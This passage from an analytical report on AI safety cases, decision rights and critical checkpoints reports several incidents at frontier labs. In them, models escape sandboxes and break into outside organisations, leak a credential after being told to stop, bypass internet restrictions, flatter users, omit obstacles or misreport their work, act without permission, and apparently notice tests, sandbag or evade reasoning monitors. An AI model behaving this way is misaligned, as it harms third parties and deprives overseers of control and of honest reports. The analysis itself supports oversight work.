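Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, argue that frontier AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. In older industries, engineers develop the case from the start of design until the system goes out of use, whereas AI researchers have mostly written about the moment of deployment. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

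If the invented developer's engineers wait until the RL run is ready before writing the safety case, they will probably look for evidence that the existing sandbox is good enough. If they start while designing the run, they might notice that half the tasks don't need a network connection and remove it from those tasks.

The papers that Feakins and colleagues criticise already contain partial answers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* defines development to include design, training and fine-tuning, and Feakins and colleagues accept that it briefly discusses assurance over a system's whole life. Clymer and colleagues wrote that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues admitted that there was still little clarity about what such cases would look like. Feakins and colleagues consider this too little, and they seem right about the 2024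 papers. OpenAI's guidelines have since moved some of the work of making a safety case into training, though still for only one part of a model's life.

Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the work into separate cases, such as one for pretraining, because decisions at different stages affect one another. A developer with several critical checkpoints must make several decisions, but it can keep a single case and update it for each one. The argument for internal use would then include what staff learned during the RL run, and if an assumption later proved wrong, the developer could see which earlier approvals had relied on it.

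Whether safety cases should have fixed limits is harder to settle. Clymer and colleagues suggest that safety case arguments could be made into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues criticise this because they think a safety case should change as people learn more. But if a developer can rewrite its case after a disappointing test, it can usually find an argument for going ahead. It would be safer to fix the limits before the test and allow only the argument to change afterwards.

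They are also sceptical of "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues proposed reviewing these alongside safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues point out that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, and that authorities including the UK's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. OpenAI's dissenting report is much like a risk case, but the ministry's decision is a weak argument against the report because the dissenter criticises the safety case and doesn't replace it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case wrote counter-cases for similar reasons.

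The worst outcome for a safety case is what engineers call *paper safety*, a document that a company produces to confirm a decision it has already made. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a related worry that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", meaning that it distorts how people weigh evidence, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a model is safe tends to look for reasons to think so. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They credit AI researchers with rigorous evaluation methods and don't accuse them of wanting rubber stamps.

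A well-structured argument can also give false confidence if its list of hazards is incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. They also warn that new safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management. A developer could support every sub-claim about break-outs and produce a case that looks convincing without ever considering that the model might harm someone through a tool it is allowed to use.

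Greenblatt's worry is a strong reason not to let the training team write and judge its own safety case, but a weaker reason to drop safety cases altogether. Someone at the checkpoint still has to reach a decision from the evidence, and their argument is harder to challenge if it isn't written down.

### Putting a number on confidence

The developer might also want to know how confident it should be in the whole case. If it is $p_i$ sure of each of $k$ sub-claims, the chance that they are all true is at least

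$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

If a developer is 95% sure of each of three sub-claims, it can be at least 85% sure that all three are true. With ten sub-claims, that minimum falls to 50%, or to about 60% if the sub-claims are independent. To be 95% sure of all three, the developer needs to be about 98.3% sure of each, which takes about 37% more clean tests per sub-claim than 95% does.

That covers only the doubts that the tests measure. The argument itself may have a flaw, such as an unnoticed route out of the sandbox. Suppose the developer expects 0.1 harmful break-outs if the argument is sound and 5 if it is flawed, and thinks there is a 10% chance of a flaw. The overall expected number is

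$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.59$$

This is almost six times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if better results within the existing argument halved the 0.1 to 0.05, the total would only fall to about 0.55, so the developer should probably spend the next month looking for flaws. The 10% is a guess, though, and a team under pressure could easily persuade itself that the right figure is 1%.

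Two of the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case tried a more formal method, called *confirmation theory*, which asks how much more likely a result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. One way to use this is with Bayes' rule for odds. If $C$ is the claim and $E$ the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

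All 60 practice break-outs failed. Suppose this result had a 90% chance if the model is unable to break out, and a 30% chance if it is able but the testers prompted it poorly or it held back. The result then triples the odds that the model is unable, so a person who was 50% sure of this beforehand should now be 75% sure. If a capable model had only a 3% chance of failing every time, the same result would make that person about 97% sure.

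The result therefore depends mostly on how likely a capable model is to fail the test, and nobody has good data on that. The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they didn't find the outputs directly useful. They recommend the exercise only if there is time.

Assurance 2.0 sets a different standard, *indefeasible confidence*, which means that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to judge which doubts are credible, and for frontier AI a few may always remain. The invented developer could calculate what its tests can measure and list the remaining doubts in writing. It would not start the run if an unanswered doubt could push the expected number of break-outs above 0.1.

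## Who can stop a run or a release, and who checks them

A safety case may show that a run is too risky, but the run can still go ahead if nobody who reads the case has the power to stop it. A checkpoint needs at least four roles, and the invented developer might fill them like this for its full RL run:

- The training team wants to proceed. It writes the safety case and collects the evidence.
- A named executive owns the risk. She makes sure the safeguards exist and answers to the board if the run does harm.
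- A committee decides whether the run meets its criteria. Nobody on it earns a bonus for starting on time.
- A checker from outside the team looks for faults in the plan, then confirms that staff are following it. The checker reports to the board, so the executive can't bury the findings.

The executive could also be the head of training, who knows the run best and can fix problems quickly, but then she shouldn't sit on the committee. Under OpenAI's guidelines, one of the people who can veto an RL run is the head of research, who may well want it to go ahead.

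Stopping a run should take fewer people than starting one. In the invented plan, the security engineer on call can pause the run alone, but only the committee can restart it, because a mistaken pause wastes a few hours of computing and a mistaken restart could let the model escape. The public rules that Carlucci and colleagues examined got this backwards, since they named nobody who could reduce a model's deployment.

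### Validation and verification

The checker has two different jobs, which food safety teams call validation and verification. *Validation* asks whether the plan would control the hazard if everyone followed it. *Verification* asks whether people are following it. A patty plant validates its cooking limit by showing that it kills enough bacteria, and verifies its work by testing the thermometer and going through the oven records. For the invented developer, the questions might be:

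| Part of the plan | Validation | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Release test | Do the tasks resemble customers' work? | Did testers run all 3,000 tasks on the version that will go out? |
| Monitor | Would it catch a break-out unlike the planted ones? | Did it read every session? |
| Response to a failure | Would cutting off stored passwords prevent the harm? | Did the engineer do it within an hour? |

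Verifying that a monitor ran as required is usually easier than establishing that it would catch a break-out. If the monitor skipped 1% of sessions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one skipped session. But no sample of records can show whether the monitor would catch a kind of break-out that nobody has thought of.

Verifying that a company follows its plan does not show that the plan is adequate. Good verification would have caught the RL runs in which OpenAI's graders accidentally saw the models' reasoning. But an auditor who confirmed before the July breach that staff were following OpenAI's plan would have missed the main problem, which was that the company had underestimated its model.

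### Decision rights at three developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe who makes these decisions in varying detail. The table draws on OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework.

| Developer | Who decides | Who advises or oversees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive, or someone he designates | An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision |
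| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, receive the decision before it takes effect |
| Google DeepMind | Corporate governance bodies, such as its safety councils | No separate overseer clearly named |

At OpenAI and Anthropic, investors hold the person with the final say responsible for growth. That person may still decide well, but the pressure for growth makes the board's role important. OpenAI's overseer is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

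OpenAI's written rule for releases is that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it first adds measures that reduce the risk enough. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement, so a checker knows what to look for later. The rules for the steps before release leave more to discretion. In its November account of the three stages, OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" review and oversee its decisions. Outsiders can't tell from this whether a particular RL run reached either body.

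This kind of wording is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave each company a score, supporting quotations and suggestions for each criterion. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

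| Area | Median score | Score for the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which companies can improve without new science. A company can appoint a risk officer next month, whereas measuring deception reliably may take years. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

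Most companies were also vague about go/no-go decisions. They used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Unless a company sets that limit in advance, it can declare almost any result acceptable after seeing it.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies on their documents, so a company with a careful safety team and a vague framework would get a low mark. They gave credit for commitments without judging their quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. The study came out before OpenAI published its guidelines for RL runs and before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the ranking may have changed. But an outsider can hold a company only to what it has published, so a low mark for a vague framework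 seems fair.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Main question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months, with selected models, saved snapshots, training data and monitoring records |
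| METR | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in its largest RL run? | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected tests and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings show during training? | Researchers at OpenAI, using Goodfire's tools |

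These are good questions, and nearly all of them concern validation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the question of whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its safeguards. Any plan that relies on reading the reasoning needs an answer to that. But, as thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The company has largely left that verification to itself, although it has brought in outsiders to test its plans.

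Goodfire is the least like an independent checker. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

The terms also limit what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce controls its own report and takes no payment, but that OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction matters for checkpoints because a model reviewed before an RL run or its first internal use is always unreleased. If OpenAI then decides not to release the model, the public may never see the findings.

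The complete report goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can act on it. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, Transluce can take the dispute to the committee. Transluce will also say publicly which requests OpenAI refused. These rights are valuable, since a company that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to grant them.

Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo might be able to establish this from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

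Many researchers argue that this falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would probably deter an employee who wants to report a cover-up.

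METR said in October that outside investigators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes this standard and notes that OpenAI admitted METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce, which has no such dispute with the company, also says that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

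Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more, and getting no good answer. The three may have a grievance, but they had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the July breach, so they know how such access works in practice.

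OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Some limits are reasonable, because giving six outsiders access to everything would increase the risk of weights or customer data leaking. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is normal practice for security holes. But security doesn't explain why an assessor needs approval to listen to a worried engineer, and the critics seem right on this point.

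Anthropic made its pledge first but has shown less public progress. It doesn't seem to have named assessors or published their terms by the end of November. Before the pledge, it had allowed something similar on a small scale. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining that he was an evil version of its model Claude and looking for ways to run copies of himself undetected.

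That exercise contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release was due. This suits internal checkpoints better than a review tied to each release. But the companies had to approve any non-public information METR disclosed, and METR had no say in whether they should continue.

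### What binds a developer to its limits

A developer can rewrite its own framework. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose influence over how the technology develops. It also believed that a company acting alone could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards. So it separated what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and promised regular public reports on risk.

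The argument about pace is serious, but under the new condition, two developers who are level don't have to stop, because neither has a significant lead. Yet a close race is when both are most likely to cut corners. Chris Painter of METR also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm the way a critical checkpoint is meant to.

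Anthropic's later six-week delay shows that a company may stop without having promised to. But its rivals can't plan around a stop that depends on the company's judgement at the time, and its own engineers have no rule to point to.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a softer version of the same escape clause. In it, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk relative to one another could all weaken their standards together.

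Laws are harder to rewrite, but most of them require disclosure and leave the decision to stop with the developer.

| Instrument | What it requires | Does it require a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A decision on whether risks are acceptable before the developer proceeds | Yes, if the developer finds them unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow | Only if the framework does |
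| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar published framework, and reports of serious incidents | Only if the framework does |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Not on its reported terms, and nobody can enforce it in court |

The EU Code is the closest of these to a critical checkpoint. Developers that sign it agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must reduce them before continuing, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, which is mandatory. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer or demand that it withdraw a model.

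Each developer defines "acceptable" for itself, which is the weak point. Under its compliance document, OpenAI applies its risk process to released models and, for some risks, to models it uses internally. An RL run on a model that nobody uses yet might fall outside that process, even though the Code covers development.

California's law turns a company's promises into legal duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to stop at 1 unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks. The law may therefore reward vague frameworks unless regulators or customers insist on precise ones. New York's bill, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the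 final law follows California's approach.

Courts may set limits that legislators did not. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general described the July breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits follow harm, but the prospect of one gives a risk owner a strong argument for stopping a run or release before harm occurs.

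The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary but has had some effect. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord. An outside auditor could also provide some of the missing verification if the companies let the auditor check whether staff followed the rules at each checkpoint.

### The case for shared limits

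A developer that stops alone may fall behind rivals that carry on. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI makes this argument for common standards, which it thinks would let companies keep developing more capable models without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI cites its own pause, which it made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

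The argument is easy to put into numbers. Let $B$ be what a hold is worth to the developer, mainly through avoided accidents, $C$ the direct cost of the delay, and $L$ the extra loss if a rival keeps going. If the chance that the rival keeps going is $q$, holding is worthwhile when

$$B > C + qL$$

Suppose $B$ is 30, $C$ is 10 and $L$ is 40 (all invented, in millions of dollars). If the rival is certain to continue, holding costs 50 and the developer won't hold. If the rival is certain to stop, holding costs 10 and is worthwhile. The developer should hold whenever it thinks the chance that the rival will continue is below 50%.

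A shared limit works by lowering $q$, so it depends on whether companies can check on one another. If a rival can secretly exceed the limit, $q$ may stay high even if the rival has signed an agreement. This is the main practical objection to OpenAI's proposal. Outsiders can't verify the perplexity scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its private code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

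Companies that never join are another problem. A developer in another country, or one that publishes its weights, could overtake everyone who stopped. OpenAI says governments increasingly link the most powerful systems to national security and competitiveness, which makes it harder to imagine all of them accepting the same limit. An agreement among the leading developers could still be worthwhile if outsiders are far behind, since their $L$ would then be small. But it would need a rule for what happens when an outsider catches up.

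Shared limits could also harm competition. OpenAI argues that commercial rivalry gives users more choice and prevents power from becoming concentrated. A common standard would protect the richest laboratories from newer rivals if it required a monitoring system that only they could afford. Competition authorities are also wary of companies that agree among themselves to delay products. These are good reasons to have a public body approve the limits, and to let any developer that meets the criteria proceed.

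A shared limit also has to be acceptable to the company least willing to stop, which may make it too loose. It should therefore serve as a minimum standard and leave each developer free to stop earlier.

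## What happened when checkpoints were tested in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped frontier work over safety, and some of these stops were much closer to a critical checkpoint than others. The useful details in each case are which step the company stopped, whether it had set a criterion beforehand, what revealed the failure, what the company did and for how long, and what allowed work to resume. The companies seldom published a limit before a model missed it, so outsiders must infer some of these details from later statements.

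### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*.

A week later, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had gone through a release review. It scored well on standard tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dismissed their concern. It released the update because of the good test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

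The trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because people often like flattery. OpenAI also thought the problem came partly from a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was much the same signal the company used to check the model in the trial.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The correction was quick because the old version was ready, but the faulty one had already been in general use for several days.

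This release had a gate but no criterion for the behaviour that mattered, and nobody had decided beforehand how much a tester's doubts should count. A company can't cancel a launch whenever someone has a vague bad feeling, but it could require a specific test in response before launching. In this case, the test might have taken a few days. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and the user trials looked good.

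### Two failures in internal use

OpenAI had trouble with internal deployment before the July 2026 breach. Infobae's *OpenAI frenó el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados tras un escape* (2026) describes a May case in which a "particularly persistent" model was working on a formal mathematical proof with a researcher. When it got stuck, it proposed taking another team's work. The researcher told it twice to build the proof itself. The model agreed but kept trying to get the other team's material, and in the process it published the researcher's access credential where anyone could see it.

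The researcher, not a monitor, told the security team, which immediately disabled the credentials of everyone involved and, as a precaution, those of every OpenAI employee. The model stayed out of service for two weeks. Replacing everyone's credentials was a thorough response, since nobody had to work out exactly how far the leak had spread. The public didn't hear about the incident until September.

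OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, covers what may be the same model or a similar one. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of its work from start to finish, and gave users more control over it.

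In this case there was a checkpoint, but it let through a model that it should have stopped. The tests were mostly too short, or at least too unlike the real work, to show what a persistent model does after hours of failure. OpenAI changed the model in response, and it also changed the tests, which is the step a hurried company would be most likely to skip.

### The July breach

The breach of Hugging Face began during cybersecurity evaluations of several models. According to OpenAI, the breach was mainly carried out by a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company used only internally. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and they communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four unnamed services were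 affected besides Hugging Face.

A test with reduced safeguards should count as a critical checkpoint under the four selection questions, because it increases the hazard and no later step can undo a break-in. OpenAI seems to have treated the test more like routine research. The company relied on the sealed environment to contain the models, and had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the highest-risk work.

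eWEEK's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not notice the intrusion as it happened. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI's written capability limits wouldn't have helped either. They require safeguards during development only when a model reaches the Critical threshold, and OpenAI placed no model at that level until Astra, in September. The model that did the damage was below the threshold, so the rule that might have forced OpenAI to contain it properly didn't apply.

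OpenAI had to improvise most of its response. It first cut off work that could run code or reach the internet, then stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. It held its largest planned RL run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. If that hold began when OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

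Smaller runs continued during the five-week hold and gave OpenAI evidence about the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. This was a sensible use of the time, because the company would have learned very little by leaving its chips idle. By 1 September the largest run had restarted, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, presumably because each kind of work had to meet the new requirements separately.

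The restart condition had two weaknesses. OpenAI wrote it after the breach, under pressure to resume its research, and OpenAI alone decided when the condition had been met. A company in that position could easily convince itself to set a condition it was about to meet anyway, though neither weakness proves that the restart came too early.

### Astra in August

On 7 August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra before any accident had happened. Astra had played no part in the July breach. In a statement reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the company said the model had done well enough in preliminary tests that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time".

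Of these cases, this one comes closest to a critical checkpoint with its criterion fixed beforehand. OpenAI had already defined the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. The framework also required safeguards during development for a model that met the threshold.

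It did not specify which safeguards, so OpenAI worked those out in August. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company paused internal activities involving Astra until they met stricter security controls. Some training and testing met them and could continue, but on 18 August a significant number of workloads still could not resume until engineers moved them to better-protected environments. This restart condition is clear, and someone outside the team could check it.

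Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI was the first frontier laboratory to commit to slowing the release of one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI told the White House about the delay without being asked.

The suspicion was right. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and in the process it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September.

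In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, partly because of a test modelled on the July breach. Staff gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the agents had escaped, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

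The difference is impressive, but it is hard to know how far to trust the zero. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests (an invented figure), a clean result would still allow a true rate of about 3%. More importantly, thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without saying so. A model that recognised the planted targets as bait would get the same perfect score as one that respected the rules. OpenAI was right not to rely on this result alone. It also limited access to the model's strongest cyber abilities and monitored its actions after release.

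### Twelve minutes to notice, two and a half hours to stop

The 20 September incident happened during a training run that had a written safety argument. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the argument's two assumptions, which were that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it.

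The model was supposed to identify the writer of a blog post by searching a stored copy of the web. When this didn't work, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Some of the questions asked how to get wider internet access. Infobae gives the times:

| Time | Event | Minutes since the escape |
|---|---|---|
| About 9:50 | The model gets past the restrictions | 0 |
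| 10:02 | The monitoring system flags it | 12 |
| 10:05 | A person confirms the alert | 15 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run | 164 |

Detection had improved greatly since July, when OpenAI took about a week after the attack to trace it to its own agents, but the response had not improved as much. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts applied to this alert, staff should have stopped the run by about 10:35, two hours before they did.

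The automatic stop had failed, which left staff unsure whether the run was supposed to stop. An automatic stop that fails can be worse than having none, since people may assume somebody has cleared a run that is still going. OpenAI's later 35-second stop makes shutting down a run faster and more reliable, but staff still need to know when they are expected to use it.

After stopping the run, OpenAI decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had made further attempts to break the system. This condition was more specific than the one OpenAI had given in August for restarting its largest run, which was to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. But OpenAI didn't say what result from the further attempts would be good enough.

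OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Radar Digital and IT之家 both report an 11-day halt, counted from the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause somewhat later, so that pause was probably shorter.

OpenAI also permanently abandoned the model. The model had broken the rules even though the training reward already penalised what it did, so there was no faulty scorer to repair and little reason to expect that more of the same training would work. Abandoning the model was expensive, but it was probably the right decision. For the runs that continued, OpenAI blocked the route in two independent ways, and it later stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training.

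### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in internal tests. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi, the main problems were that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead without asking permission and at times used outside tools even where this might be unsafe.

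The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy. That improvement may share a cause with one of the problems, since a model that has learned to keep going may also do so when it lacks permission.

This time the release gate worked. As with GPT-4o, the evidence was partly about how the model communicates, but OpenAI now had tests for the behaviour and acted on them before customers got the model. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by stopping the release, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still a strong model to sell. Altman described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business. Stopping a release that OpenAI badly needed would have been stronger evidence of the company's resolve.

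Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI has not published a number for that bar, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell. She also said that the bar is extremely high when OpenAI ships a model to users, which suggests a lower bar for internal use. For a model that exceeds its permissions, it seems the internal bar should be the higher one, because employees' systems hold some of the most valuable things the model could reach.

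Engadget reported that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and then reward the correct behaviour in new RL runs on the same base model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests of the next version's models, is dated 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving tool use, but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when it reported on its work. So the new model seems to be roughly back to GPT-6 Astra's level at staying within its authorised scope, but it is still less candid in one respect. Lack of candour was one of the two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1.

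One reasonable defense of the release is that leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than lying about a finished task, and that the other results were similar to those of a model already on sale. However, a user who asks whether a payment system works may make the same mistake whether the model lies about finishing the task or doesn't mention that half the tests wouldn't run. OpenAI's summary compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it withheld. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's results and a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra stayed within the limit that GPT-6.1 Astra had exceeded or whether OpenAI relaxed the limit.

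The tests may also be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. He points to biology, where OpenAI's own results slipped slightly while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. His best guess is that the model noticed the tests and held back. The two groups may have tested different skills, so the disagreement is far from proof, but it should make a reviewer hesitate before accepting a pass.

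### Anthropic's halts

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic suggested that it didn't need one, saying that its own safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, going back to April. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

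The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since pausing the riskiest environments is a smaller step than pausing RL training on the latest models. But if the safeguards reliably prevented this kind of misbehaviour, it is hard to see why the environments needed a pause.

The steps were evaluations and RL, the same ones that caused trouble at OpenAI. Like OpenAI, Anthropic acted only after a model had got into someone else's systems. Anthropic had removed its general promise to pause in February, so its decision to stop particular environments looks improvised, although it may have had internal rules for this.

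### What the public record leaves out

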